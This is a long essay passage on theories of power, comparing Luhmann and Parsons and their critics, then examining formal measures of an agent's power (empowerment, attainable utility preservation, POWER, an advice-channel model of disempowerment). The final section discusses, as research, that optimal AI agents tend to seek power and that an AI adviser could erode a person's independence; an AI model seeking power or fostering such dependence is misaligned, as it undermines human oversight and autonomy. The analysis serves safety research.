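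This makes modern states sensitive to provocation, as Zakošek notes. Protesters who sit down in the entrance of a ministry may want the police to drag them away in front of cameras. If the minister sends the police, she has to use force she would rather have kept in reserve, and if she doesn't, everyone can see that her staff can't get in to work.

### Offers that become threats

The inspector could also offer the shopkeeper 30 to replace the fridge. Replacing it would cost her 20, so she would gain 10 by accepting, and there would be no sanction that both of them wanted to avoid. Luhmann classed such offers under money. He agreed with Baldwin about how rewards differ from threats, but Baldwin wanted to discuss both as forms of power. Luhmann thought this would make power impossible to distinguish from money or love.

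However, people come to rely on rewards. Suppose the ministry has paid the shopkeeper 30 a year to stock vaccine, and she has hired an assistant because of that income. The inspector now says the payments will stop unless she buys the fridge. She would lose 30 by refusing and 20 by complying, so she complies. The ministry also wants to avoid stopping the payments, because it would lose a supplier. The reward has therefore given the inspector an avoidance alternative.

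Luhmann thought positive sanctions turn into negative ones so regularly that he formulated this as a law. In the most familiar case, employment, a wage attracts someone to a job, and once she has a mortgage to pay, the prospect of dismissal gives her employer power over her.

The same 30 units may therefore work as money one year and as power the next, depending on what the shopkeeper counts on. This fits Luhmann's view that power exists in what people expect and communicate. But an investigator can't classify a payment from the accounts, and has to find out when each party began to count on it.

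### Chains of offices

The shopkeeper stands to lose 100 from the inspector's threat only because other people will act on it. He needs a court to confirm the closure, a locksmith to change the locks and police to come if she breaks in. *Power (Macht)* describes this dependence by calling power reflexive, because power refers to other power and develops only where it can connect with that other power.

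Offices turn these connections into chains. The minister directs a regional director, who directs the inspector, who gives an order to the shopkeeper. Everyone between the minister and the shopkeeper is a power-subject in one relationship and a power-holder in the next. The minister can affect a fridge in a shop she has never heard of because each person in the chain uses the choice of the person above as a premise and adds detail to it. She decides that vaccine must stay cold, the director decides which towns to inspect first, and the inspector decides that this fridge is inadequate.

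The chain also makes the inspector's threat easier to believe, because the regional director has power over him. If the shopkeeper refuses to replace her old fridge, the inspector can close the shop, which would leave him 10 worse off, or back down. If nobody would mind his backing down, he would do so, and a shopkeeper who foresaw this would keep her fridge. But if the director will reprimand him for backing down, and the reprimand would leave him 30 worse off, he does better to close the shop, so the shopkeeper has a reason to believe him.

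In an organization, this works only as long as members want to stay. Luhmann adopted the view that members accept instructions in exchange for their membership. An inspector who has another job lined up has little to fear from a reprimand, so the chain may break there without the minister noticing.

People lower in the chain also have power. Luhmann remarked that a power-holder often needs willing staff, who can keep her unsure how willing they are. An assistant who controls access to the minister can make a regional director wait a week for an appointment. As uncertainty spreads through an organization in this way, so does power. Even when the shopkeeper is sure to obey, nobody knows in advance exactly what the ministry will demand, so anyone who can reduce that uncertainty has something others want.

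Luhmann therefore agreed with Parsons that one party can gain power without another losing it. He argued that superiors and subordinates can both gain power when they deal with each other more intensively. If the minister starts meeting her inspectors every week, she can direct more of their work and they can influence more of her decisions.

### Rank and law instead of trials of strength

If the inspector and the shopkeeper had to find out each time which of them was stronger, he would bring policemen, she would bring her customers, and the order about the fridge would be delayed. A society that settled every order this way could carry out very few of them. People instead use rank to judge in advance who is stronger. They know that the regional director outranks the inspector, and they act accordingly without testing whether the director could have him dismissed.

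Rank is one of several symbols that replace actual contests. Others include state parades, flags and the official cards that inspectors carry. Luhmann thought such displays were necessary because people stop taking power into account if they never see it, and he saw little point in distinguishing between having power and using it. A power-holder who relies only on displays may tempt others to test whether he can back them up. If he simply gets things done, he will face questions about his right to do so.

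Even war may be partly symbolic. Guzzini asks whether a battlefield, too, is only a substitute for power, and calls it a borderline case. A battle settles disputes partly because states accept that battles do so, but it also physically prevents the loser from fighting on.

Rank has a weakness as a code. It distinguishes superiors from inferiors, and everyone would rather be superior. It gives the shopkeeper no reason to accept the lower position, and by itself the distinction can lead to a fight over who gets the higher one. Luhmann thought that power therefore needed a second code, which law supplies by distinguishing what is legal from what is illegal. The shopkeeper can accept the inspector's order as lawful without conceding that he is a better or a stronger person. (In politics, the distinction between government and opposition does something similar.)

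Law also prevents the stronger party from always winning. If the regulations allow her type of fridge, the shopkeeper can take the inspector to court, and the officials who would have enforced his order must then enforce a ruling in her favor. She temporarily has the state's force on her side, although her rank hasn't changed. Zakošek points out that this second coding keeps being in the right separate from being powerful.

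Being able to look up the regulation saves both sides effort. The inspector doesn't have to convince her that he would win a struggle, and she doesn't have to gather allies before every inspection. Force is still possible if one of them ignores the regulation, but law determines when anyone may use it.

### What Luhmann kept from Parsons and what he dropped

Luhmann kept Parsons's ideas that power is a generalized medium comparable with money, that it is opposed to compulsion, and that its total amount can grow. His versions of power inflation and deflation also resemble Parsons's. But he removed most of what had connected these ideas in Parsons's theory.

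| | Parsons | Luhmann |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a medium does | It makes exchange possible, including exchange between subsystems of society | It makes people likelier to accept a communication they could refuse |
| Why a power-subject complies | A binding obligation serves collective goals, and others are presumed ready to enforce it | Compliance is the way to escape an outcome that both parties want to avoid |
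| The place of legitimation | Part of the definition of power | Outside the definition, though law makes acceptance easier |
| Power inflation | A collectivity has more binding commitments than it can fulfil | Power-holders demand what power-subjects can't do |
| Power deflation | The trust behind commitments collapses | Power-holders can't use all that power offers, and keep resorting to force or giving up |

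Luhmann dropped exchange and so escaped Baldwin's objections about circulation and the lack of a common unit. In his later work he also replaced Parsons's notion of generalization, describing a medium as a large stock of loosely connected possibilities from which people form definite but temporary combinations. For example, the inspector's order to replace the fridge is finished once the new one is running, and he can draw on the same medium for his next order.

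Luhmann's larger change was to drop integration through shared values. Because Parsons relied on shared goals, he had no clear account of apartheid South Africa. Luhmann's concept applies to white and black South Africans alike, since it requires only that people treat the government's decisions as premises for their own in order to avoid something worse. He also doesn't have to decide whose goals count as the nation's.

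This breadth means that Luhmann can no longer say, as Parsons could, that a robber has no power because his demand serves no common purpose. A robber who demands a wallet at knifepoint presents his victim with two packages, much as the inspector does, and would presumably rather not use the knife. His threat does lack the general symbols that let an inspector's order work on strangers all over the country, and the law condemns it. The difference between taxation and extortion then depends on how widely a code is used and what the law permits.

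Zakošek suspects that Luhmann returned to the theories he had wanted to leave behind. Luhmann set out to describe power as communication between two parties who both make choices, rather than as domination, but he made physical force a general condition of power and gave great weight to the state's control over its use. In the shop example, the fact that the shopkeeper would lose 100 if the shop closed depends on the court, the locksmith and, ultimately, the police.

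Luhmann could reply, much as Parsons could about the soldiers in a coup, that the police themselves act on orders they could refuse. But this reply is about the police, while Zakošek's objection is about people who comply because they know what would happen if they didn't.

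## Luhmann's confinement of power to politics, and its critics

In *Macht*, Luhmann expressly denied that power matters only in politics, or truth only in science. In a passage that Guzzini translates, he wrote that wherever people communicate, they probably take into account that they could harm each other, which gives them influence over one another. In his later work, however, he made power the medium of politics in particular. Critics think this left him unable to describe much of what people call power.

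### A society without a top

In Luhmann's later work, society consists of communications rather than people, so a nurse's private doubts about a vaccine are not part of society until she tells somebody. Her remark can then lead to a question, a complaint or a new study.

Some communications connect mainly with others of the same kind. A baker can pay the miller because customers have paid her, and the miller can use the same money to pay someone else. Luhmann borrowed the term autopoiesis from biology for systems that reproduce themselves from their own earlier operations. A function system is a part of society that does this with its own code. The economy's code is payment/non-payment, science's is true/untrue, and law's is legal/illegal.

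A system's code doesn't determine how it should be applied. Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021), in *Unlocking Luhmann*, explain that each system also needs programs, which in science are theories and methods. Other systems can affect the programs but not the code. A minister can refuse to pay for a vaccine trial, which prevents anyone from learning whether the vaccine works, but she can't make "the vaccine works" true by signing an order.

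In Luhmann's view, none of these systems stands above the rest, so a government can't decide what is scientifically true. Baraldi and colleagues add that no institution can represent society as a whole in its relation to its surroundings, and give ecological problems as an example. A polluted river may be a cost to a factory, a case for a court, a topic for a biologist and an election issue for a party, but nobody can deal with it as all of these at once.

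The function of politics is to ensure that a society can make collectively binding decisions, and power is its medium. Politicians also communicate without using power, for instance when they debate in parliament, but politics can exist as a separate system only if power gets people to accept its decisions. Power may occur in other systems too, but according to *Power (Macht)*, it can't reproduce itself there as it does in politics.

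### Three versions of Luhmann's concept

Guzzini traces this result through three stages. In 1975 Luhmann combined Parsons's ideas with American research on social exchange and on who ran particular towns. That research explained events by the choices of individuals, while Luhmann wanted to explain them by social systems. Guzzini considers the mixture unstable and is not surprised that Luhmann tried to repair it.

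The second stage is the purely communicative concept of 1981, which makes power depend on how the participants understand their own behaviour. Guzzini finds this version the most useful because it helps to explain why states argue about how to describe their relations. During the Cold War, western governments tried to stop trade and travel between East and West from being treated as matters of national security. Guzzini thinks Soviet governments resisted because they preferred to define the relationship in military terms, since they would have looked weaker in economic ones.

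This example counts against Luhmann's belief that physical force can back almost any demand. If the Soviet side was more comfortable discussing missiles than trade, the threat of force was not the West's strongest means of pressure. Guzzini remarks that nuclear warheads may not be the right means to influence interest rates.

The communicative concept also raises a problem for anyone who wants to measure power. In 1969 the political scientist Daniel Frei urged his colleagues to help politicians agree on a measure, so that diplomats would have a common basis for balancing one state against another. Luhmann argued in *Macht* that a real measure would destroy the symbols people use to estimate power, such as rank and past victories, and would therefore change what it measured. Guzzini reports that Luhmann wasn't worried about this, because he expected scientists to produce only another set of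 symbols, which politicians would ignore.

The third version came with the theory of self-reproducing systems. If a system reproduces itself through one code, and that code expresses one medium, the medium is tied to the system much more closely than before. Luhmann also stopped treating people as the link between systems. Suppose the minister meets a vaccine manufacturer, offers a good price and mentions that she is reviewing the company's licence. In the earlier theory, this was one conversation that used both money and power. In the later theory, the economy and politics each process their own side of it, and a structural coupling (Luhmann's term for a lasting link between systems) connects them.

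### Two decisions taken together

Guzzini argues that power has a small role in Luhmann's theory because Luhmann both tied power to politics and put politics on the same level as the other systems. Either decision alone could have made power more important.

Luhmann confines power to politics, which he treats as one system among many, with no special access to the others. If he had placed politics above the other systems, a government could have converted its power into money, research and schooling, and so directed the rest of society. His view would have been close to that of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who looked for power everywhere and wanted a theory of it "without the king", if he had kept the systems level but allowed power in each of them.

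Guzzini doubts that Luhmann needed to confine power to politics, since he had managed without that restriction in his earlier work. A version of the argument appeared as a chapter, *Constructivism and International Relations* (2004), in a book on Luhmann and world politics.

Even if no system stands above the others, some people may be well placed in several of them. Guzzini recommends the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu on this point. Bourdieu divided society into fields, which resemble Luhmann's systems, but his theory also includes people, who hold different amounts of economic, social and cultural capital. A professor of medicine might own shares in a vaccine company and have gone to school with the minister. Her money may help her get a laboratory, though it won't make her research true, and her scientific reputation may get her a seat on the minister's advisory board. An investigator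 who studies science, business and politics separately could miss how often the same few people are active in all three.

Guzzini admits that he may be wrong to read Luhmann as thinking that hierarchy itself declines when politics loses its place at the top. Luhmann did recognize that modern society excludes people, and thought exclusion now mattered more than the old ranks. Guzzini suspects that "exclusion" is only another name for hierarchy.

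### What calling something power does

Suppose the only chemist's shop in a village closes because the chain that owns it is losing money there. In Luhmann's terms this is an economic event, since too few people made payments. If a villager complains that the chain has power over the village, she implies that it could have acted differently and owes her an explanation.

The American political theorist William Connolly thought that attributing power to someone is more like accusing him than describing him. Peter Morriss, a philosopher of power, disagreed, because we often ask about power for other reasons, such as to learn what we can achieve, what others could do to us, or how well a society meets its members' needs. Guzzini accepts this, but he thinks that *calling* something power typically leads people to see it as something that somebody could change, rather than as fate, and so as needing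 justification. In a later article, *The concept of power: a constructivist analysis* (2005), he concludes that no neutral definition of power is available, because its meaning always depends on a theory.

From this point of view, Luhmann's narrow concept has political consequences, intended or not, because it gives people no way to call the closure of the shop an exercise of power. Guzzini also finds the reasoning circular. Luhmann's reason for politics to leave such matters to the economy is that modern society has divided into systems, but that description comes from his own theory. Guzzini compares the result with Margaret Thatcher's claim that there is no alternative.

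Morgner and King report similar complaints in their introduction to Luhmann's *Trust and Power*. Critics saw an agenda for a smaller state behind the theory and accused it of reducing human beings to objects. Morgner and King reply that Luhmann never thought social systems could exist without people, and that he stayed out of political debates to protect his position as a social scientist. This is a fair defence of his motives, but Guzzini's objection concerns the effects of his vocabulary when other people use it.

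Luhmann's theory does have a place for protest, which Baraldi and colleagues describe as a way for society to observe and reject itself from within. But they say protest movements can't offer an alternative to the division of society into function systems, so protesters may change a policy without changing the boundaries between those systems. This seems to confirm part of Guzzini's complaint.

A better reply is that responsibility doesn't depend on the word "power". A man who leaves a gate open is responsible for the sheep that wander onto the road, although he has no power over the drivers who hit them. The villagers can likewise ask the chain's directors to justify closing the shop while agreeing that the directors gave nobody an order. Using "power" to start such debates is also risky because it encourages people to look for a culprit, when the shop may have closed because most of the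 villagers had moved away.

Luhmann's theory also contains a warning to governments that want to take responsibility for everything. Baraldi and colleagues point out that a welfare state has to work largely through money and law, neither of which can educate or cure anyone. For example, a government can hire teachers and make school compulsory, but neither measure ensures that a child understands fractions.

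### Power over what people want

Drawing on Foucault, the sociologist Christian Borch argued that Luhmann ties power to negative sanctions and so misses power that shapes what people want and how they see themselves. Luhmann's account covers the inspector's threat, which changes the shopkeeper's options but not her wishes.

A mother might write down her baby's weight every week, compare it with a printed chart and feel that she has failed when she misses a vaccination appointment. Nobody has threatened her, but she has learned from nurses, leaflets and other mothers what a responsible parent does, and she wants to be one. Foucault's term for this process, *assujettissement*, covers both becoming a subject and being subjected. Guzzini explains that it concerns the person as the place where empowering and disempowering relations meet. The mother can spot an illness early and argue with a doctor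 about it, but she also judges herself by a standard she didn't choose.

Luhmann did count routine obedience to regulations as power, but regulations, unlike the weight chart, are backed by a penalty, even if nobody thinks about it.

Luhmann's theory of the mind suggests an answer to Borch. Baraldi and colleagues explain that, for Luhmann, communication can only offer stimuli, which each mind processes in its own way. It can't determine what anyone thinks, so all socialization is "self-socialization". Two mothers may get the same leaflet, and one starts a weekly record while the other uses the leaflet to light the stove. If power simply determined what people want, this difference would be hard to explain.

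The answer only partly succeeds. An advertiser can't determine what any one person thinks either, but he can know that a certain poster will get about three people in a hundred to try a new soap. A health service that sends the same message to every new mother for thirty years can probably change what most mothers expect of themselves, even if each mother forms those expectations herself. This is enough for Borch's argument, though he would still have to explain why we should call it power rather than, for example, education.

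### The case for a narrow concept

Guzzini concedes that Luhmann had good reasons for wanting a narrow concept of power. Some theorists define power as the capacity to bring about significant consequences, and Guzzini points out that this doesn't distinguish power from love. If a man gives up his job to look after his sick daughter, she has brought about significant consequences. We could say that she has power over him, but we would have to explain that power by his love for her.

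A very wide concept of power also tends to produce circular explanations. An investigator sees that prices fell after a large firm entered a market, infers that the firm has power, and then cites its power to explain why prices fell. She still doesn't know whether the firm threatened its rivals, undercut them or just made a better product.

Luhmann could add that money solves a different problem from power. An inspector who gives an order needs someone else to act, whereas a rich man who buys the last house by the lake needs everyone else to do nothing, although they would have liked the house too. According to Baraldi and colleagues, others are more willing to accept an owner's choices in a money economy because whoever uses money passes it on. The seller of the house, for example, can now buy something she wants. This explanation does not cover truth and love, which need their own.

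This is a strong argument for separating threats from payments, findings and affection, but a much weaker one for assigning threats to politics, because people also threaten each other in offices, laboratories and marriages.

### A central bank raises interest rates

Suppose a central bank raises its interest rate from 3 to 5 per cent, and the commercial banks pass on the whole increase. A couple with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage must pay £4,000 more interest a year. They cancel their new kitchen, and the builder lays off his apprentice.

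Under Dahl's definition, the central bank has power over the couple, because they would have bought the kitchen if rates had stayed at 3 per cent. In Luhmann's later theory, the bank has affected them through money. Nobody ordered them to cancel the kitchen, and nobody will punish them if they buy it. Power is used earlier, when parliament passes the law that gives the bank its task.

This description explains much of how the policy works. If the finance minister ordered every household to spend £4,000 less, she would need officials to check millions of households. The bank needs no officials, because the couple work out for themselves what they can afford. For the same reason, the bank can't choose which kitchens people cancel. Prices also carry little information, as Baraldi and colleagues note, so the builder may never learn whether he lost the job because of the interest rate or because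 the couple disliked his drawings.

The description is less helpful to the apprentice. He may want to know why he should lose his job to keep prices steady, and why the bank didn't stop at 4 per cent. If he says that the bank has power over him, he presents the rate rise as a decision that somebody has to defend, which is how Guzzini wants people to use the word. Luhmann could correctly reply that parliament is free to change the bank's task, but somebody first has to see the interest rate as a political question, and classing it as economic doesn't encourage this.

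Borch's approach would direct attention to the couple. They may have grown up believing that decent people pay their debts on time, which helps to explain why they gave up the kitchen instead of missing a payment. But they already believed this when they ordered the kitchen last year, so we also need the £4,000 to explain why they changed their minds this month.

### An employer threatens dismissal

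A warehouse manager tells a packer that he will lose his job unless he works on Sundays. The manager would rather not train a replacement, but the packer has more to lose, so he comes in. This is power by Luhmann's own account, although it takes place in a business.

Luhmann's later theory can accommodate the case of the manager and the packer, since it allows power to occur outside politics. He can also point to a real difference between the manager and a minister. The manager can threaten dismissal only while the firm has customers and can pay wages, and the packer's Sunday shift doesn't renew the manager's position the way winning an election renews a minister's.

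But this difference affects how long her power will last, not whether she has any. The packer may find her order much the same as an inspector's, and more people probably receive orders at work than from officials. A theory that treats politics as the proper place for power makes the most common case look like an exception. Luhmann's 1981 concept avoids this problem because it applies wherever the participants understand themselves to be giving and following orders under threat, while still distinguishing a threat from a payment.

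Luhmann's theory would not cover a packer who volunteers for Sundays. His manager posts everyone's speed on the wall each Friday, and after a year he badly wants to be at the top of the list. She hasn't threatened him, and he would say he is doing what he likes. Borch's criticism applies here, since the list has helped make him like it. If we call this power, though, we need some way to distinguish the manager from a good running coach, who might use the same kind of list. We could ask whether the packer would still want to come first if he knew why she had put up the list, and whether he could stop caring about it without losing anything else. Luhmann's theory gives us no reason to ask either question.

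## Formal measures of an agent's power and what they take as given

A programmer who wants a robot to keep its options open, or to avoid taking options away from people, needs a number that the robot can calculate. Since 2005, computer scientists have proposed several agent-indexed measures, which are formulas that assign an amount of power to a named agent in a given situation. None of the formulas includes obligations, sanctions or legitimation.

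To compare them, suppose that this year a minister of health must give her officials exactly one of four orders: vaccinate children, test drinking water, screen for tuberculosis or inspect school kitchens. The officials carry out her order with probability *p*. Otherwise the status quo remains.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated an agent's actions as messages sent through its surroundings, and asked how much of the message someone could recover by looking at the world afterwards. In symbols, an agent's empowerment is

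*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′), where *I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* given *S*′).

*A* is the agent's action and *S*′ is the later state of its surroundings. *H*(*A*) is an observer's uncertainty about the action beforehand, in bits, and *H*(*A* given *S*′) is the average uncertainty left after seeing *S*′. The difference, *I*, is the information the action carries into that state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could spread its choices among its actions, and engineers call it the channel capacity. In the original version, *A* is a sequence of *n* actions and *S*′ is the state after the last one.

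If the minister picks each order equally often, an observer who hasn't read the order starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, because two yes-or-no questions would settle which of the four it was. With probability *p* he then sees a programme running and knows what she ordered, and with probability 1 − *p* he sees the status quo and still has 2 bits of uncertainty. On average he therefore gains 2 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* bits of information. She can't raise this by favouring some orders, since it always equals *p* times the initial uncertainty, which is greatest when all four are equally likely.

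Her empowerment is thus 2 bits if the officials always carry out her order, 1.8 bits if they do so nine times in ten, and 0 if they never do. In general, an agent with no control has zero bits of empowerment, and one with perfect control over *N* distinguishable outcomes has log₂ *N* bits (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

Choosing the minister's orders at random is only a way of testing the channel, and no sensible minister would choose them that way. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, distinguishes this random choice from how an agent that seeks empowerment would act. Like Weber's definition, the formula concerns what someone could do, so the minister still has 2 bits of empowerment even if she orders vaccination every year.

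The result also depends on where we measure the effect. The 2013 introduction measures the agent's influence through the agent's own sensors, while *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets the researcher choose which parts of the future state matter. Suppose the officials do nothing but send the minister reports describing whatever programme she ordered. Her empowerment is 2 bits if we measure it in the reports she receives, but 0 if we measure it in the clinics.

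### Attainable utility and POWER

Empowerment involves no goals, but another group of measures starts from attainable utility, the most value an agent could achieve for a given goal from its present state. Suppose each of the four programmes is a possible goal, worth 1 if the officials carry it out and 0 if they don't. If the minister most wanted clean water, she would order water testing and could expect a value of *p*. The same holds for the other three goals, so her average attainable utility across the four is *p*.

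Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli used attainable utility to make artificial agents cautious. Their method, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), makes an agent pay for changing what it could achieve:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Here *s* is the present state, *a* is the action under consideration and ∅ is doing nothing. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary goals besides the main one, and *Q*ᵢ is the most value the agent could achieve for the *i*th of them after taking the action. Σ adds up the changes over the whole list. The agent then maximizes

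*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where *R* is its main reward, λ sets how cautious it is, and Scale prevents the arbitrary size of the auxiliary values from affecting the result.

Suppose *p* is 0.9, the four programmes are the auxiliary goals, and the minister considers selling the ministry's only water laboratory. The sale would reduce her attainable utility for clean water from 0.9 to 0 and leave the other three unchanged, so the penalty is 0.9. If she instead gets parliament to pass a law that raises *p* to 1, each of the four rises by 0.1 and the penalty is 0.4. The method therefore discourages an agent from either gaining or losing power. Its inventors expected designers to write the main reward imperfectly, and reasoned that an agent that stays able to pursue many unrelated goals probably stays able to pursue the right one.

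*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limits of the original method. Someone has to calculate the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and there is no guarantee about how often the agent will still misbehave. The paper proposes recalibrating λ while the agent operates to address the last two limits, which gives a statistical guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

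Turner and another group of colleagues went on to average attainable utility over a whole distribution of goals. They called the result POWER and presented it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses,

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R* is now a reward function, which assigns a value to every state. *V*(*s*, *R*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s* if *R* were its goal. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is. The discount rate γ is below 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. Turner and colleagues subtracted *R*(*s*) because an agent can't affect the state it is already in, and they added the fraction at the front to stop the result from growing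 without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that a programme, once running, is worth 1 in every later period to someone who wants it, and that a failed order leaves the status quo in place permanently. For each goal, *V* − *R* is then *p*(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = *p*γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ gives *p*, so the minister's POWER equals the simple average.

POWER and empowerment can differ by more than the factor of two that separates 2*p* from *p*. Suppose local councils will run all four programmes next year whatever the minister orders. All four goals will be met, so her POWER is 1, but her empowerment is 0 because nobody could tell from the outcome what she had ordered. Dahl would have agreed with the empowerment figure, since the minister resembles his man on the street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right.

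Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, rejects POWER partly because it reflects how good the available outcomes are, and he wants to measure an agent's ability to make outcomes different. He also objects that POWER needs a probability distribution over goals, when a particular person has particular goals. Empowerment avoids both problems, but he finds it unsuitable for measuring loss, because subtracting one amount of empowerment from another doesn't give the value that a person has lost.

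### Ten officials who watch each other

A robot arm that can reliably drop a ball into any of four bins also has 2 bits of empowerment. Its *p* depends on its motors and grip, and an engineer can estimate it by running the arm a few hundred times. The minister's *p* depends instead on officials, each of whom cares about what the others will do.

Suppose there are ten of them, and a programme runs if at least seven comply. Each will comply only if he expects at least six of the other nine to comply, because he doesn't want to work late on a programme that will fail. He also doesn't want to be one of a few who held out against a programme that succeeded.

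If all ten officials expect general compliance, they all comply, and their expectations prove correct. The same holds for general refusal. But if some comply and others refuse, they can't all be acting with good reason on correct expectations, because an official who complies with good reason has at least six others complying with him, which makes at least seven in all, while one who refuses with good reason sees at most five complying.

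| | All expect compliance | All expect refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials who comply | 10 | 0 |
| Probability that the order takes effect (*p*) | 1 | 0 |
| The minister's empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Her attainable utility, averaged over the four goals | 1 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in what ten people expect of each other. The people, their offices, the budget, the law and the validity of the minister's signature are the same in both. Yet the minister has the most power the formulas allow in one column and none in the other.

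Small events can move a ministry from one column to the other. Suppose each official expects the others to act as they did the week before. If three of the ten refuse one week, the seven who complied each saw six others complying, and the three who refused saw seven, so all ten comply the next week. If four refuse, the six who complied each saw only five others complying, so they stop. The four who refused saw six complying, so they start. Only those four comply that week, and nobody does the week after. With one more refusal, the minister loses all her power within two weeks, which is a small version of what Parsons called power deflation.

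An investigator who doesn't know which column he is looking at might put *p* at 0.9 and conclude that the minister has 1.8 bits. This could be a fair summary of his own uncertainty, but in this ministry she always has either 2 bits or 0.

The formulas are correct in both columns. They reflect the effect of the officials' expectations but take those expectations as given. The empowerment calculation treats the officials, like the roads and the weather, as part of the channel that connects the order with the later state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does the same with a robot that assists a person, averaging the robot's behaviour into the person's environment before the calculation begins.

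We could reply that the formulas were always about the minister together with her environment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* deliberately interprets empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment. On that reading, "the minister has 2 bits" is short for a statement about the minister, her officials and everything between them. This is a sensible reading, but if we accept it, we concede most of what Parsons and Luhmann wanted. To explain why she has 2 bits, we must study the environment, which consists mostly of people acting on their expectations of other people.

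### Expectations without a social system

The story of the ten officials used only what each of them wants and what each expects of the others, and no sociology. Game theorists have long studied such situations, and the problem Luhmann called double contingency is itself a game in their sense. One might therefore conclude that "social system" is a grand name for people's expectations of each other, and that Parsons and Luhmann add nothing to a good model of the game.

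This is a serious reply. The model identifies exactly two patterns that can last, and it explains why a ministry can look stable and then collapse, and why replacing one official with another of the same kind changes nothing. A game theorist can also explain why officials stop acting on the minister's signature when she resigns. If every official follows the rule "act on orders signed by whoever holds the office" and expects the others to follow it, each has a reason to keep following it.

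But the same officials could just as well sustain many other rules. They might all act on orders from the chief medical officer, or only on orders that the finance director has countersigned. Each of these rules would be self-confirming if everyone expected it. We can't tell from what the officials want which rule they follow. Adding more signals doesn't settle this, because a larger game usually has more self-confirming patterns. The modeller has to find out from the ministry's history which rule its members expect, and write it into the model.

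Heitzig and Potham (2025) make this step explicit in their formal measure of power, presented in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They give a robot a model in which each person has fixed beliefs about how other people will behave. They explain that this avoids the difficulty of games with more than one equilibrium, or pattern in which everybody is responding well to everybody else. In our ministry, the belief the modeller enters therefore determines the minister's measured power. She has 2 bits if that belief is "eight others will comply" and none if it is "three others will comply".

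We can also use the ministry to test Durkheim's claim that the properties of interaction cannot be derived from those of the people who interact. We cannot work out whether the minister's orders take effect from a complete list of what each official wants, but we can if we add what each expects of the other nine. Durkheim was therefore right if a person's properties exclude his expectations of others, but not otherwise. The example does not require us to posit a social system in addition to the officials, their actions and their expectations.

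Luhmann would not have accepted this, since he treated people's private thoughts as outside society. The example partly supports him. Suppose all ten officials would privately like to carry out the order, but nobody says so, and each takes the silence to mean that the rest will refuse. They all refuse, and their private wishes make no difference until somebody speaks. But a game theorist can also model speech, by letting each official revise his expectations after hearing a colleague.

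Systems theory can offer an explanation of why one pattern persists when others were possible. Luhmann addresses this question in his discussion of rank, law and public displays. An official who sees the minister's seal learns what she wants, and also that his colleagues have seen the same seal and have always acted on it. Parsons would add that the officials believe the programme serves a goal they share. These claims concern how expectations form and why they hold, and an investigator can test them without deciding whether systems really exist.

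The game-theoretic reply also does little to defend the measures. Even if the social system reduces to expectations among agents, it doesn't reduce to facts about *one* agent. The minister has her 2 bits because of what the officials expect of each other, and those expectations could change without her knowing until an order failed.

### When the rate of compliance changes

Nothing prevents a modeller from turning *p* into something that changes as people interact. Oberman's paper does this for a single relationship, between a person and an AI system that can only give advice. On each occasion the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what he would have done anyway. The next value of ε is

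ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how much the latest message encourages the person to rely on the adviser, and δ is how quickly reliance fades.

Oberman gives the example of someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so he stops checking, and a year later he can't find the way by himself. If he begins by following one suggestion in five (ε = 0.2), with η at 0.1 and δ at 0.02, the next value of ε is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.276. ε then keeps rising towards η / (η + δ), or about 0.83.

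He then defines a person's power as what that person can guarantee whatever the adviser does:

*W*(*x*, ε) = max min *V*.

The person picks the plan that maximizes the value *V*, assuming the adviser will send the messages that minimize it. Here *x* is the present state of the world, and each goal the person might have has its own *W*. In Oberman's smallest example, the person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to him and an easy one worth 0, and the adviser can always recommend the easy one. The person can then guarantee himself 1 − ε each time. In the driver's case this would fall from 0.8 to 0.17, even if the adviser never misused its position. Oberman intends this result, following the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea that someone is unfree if another *could* interfere with him at will.

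This makes real progress in explaining where *p* comes from, because past messages now account for present compliance. But ε depends only on what passes between one person and one adviser. The driver doesn't care whether other drivers trust the assistant, whereas each official in the ministry cares what the other nine do. The model also leaves out anyone who uses advice to form a different plan, such as a driver who infers traffic ahead from a suggested turning and takes a third route.

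Measuring power by what an agent can guarantee would also give strange results in the ministry. The minister can secure nothing without her officials' cooperation, so she would count as powerless even in a year when all ten carry out every order. So would almost anyone else who depends on cooperation. Guarding against the worst case makes sense for an AI adviser that might turn out to be hostile, but it leaves out the part of power that Parsons attributed to trust.

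### Parsons's complaint about Hobbes

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means of obtaining some future good. Parsons thought most later writers had followed Hobbes by treating power as a general "capacity to attain ends" in dealings with others, whatever the means and with or without authorization. He objected, as he did to definitions like Dahl's, that this hides the mechanism that makes one person act on another's decision.

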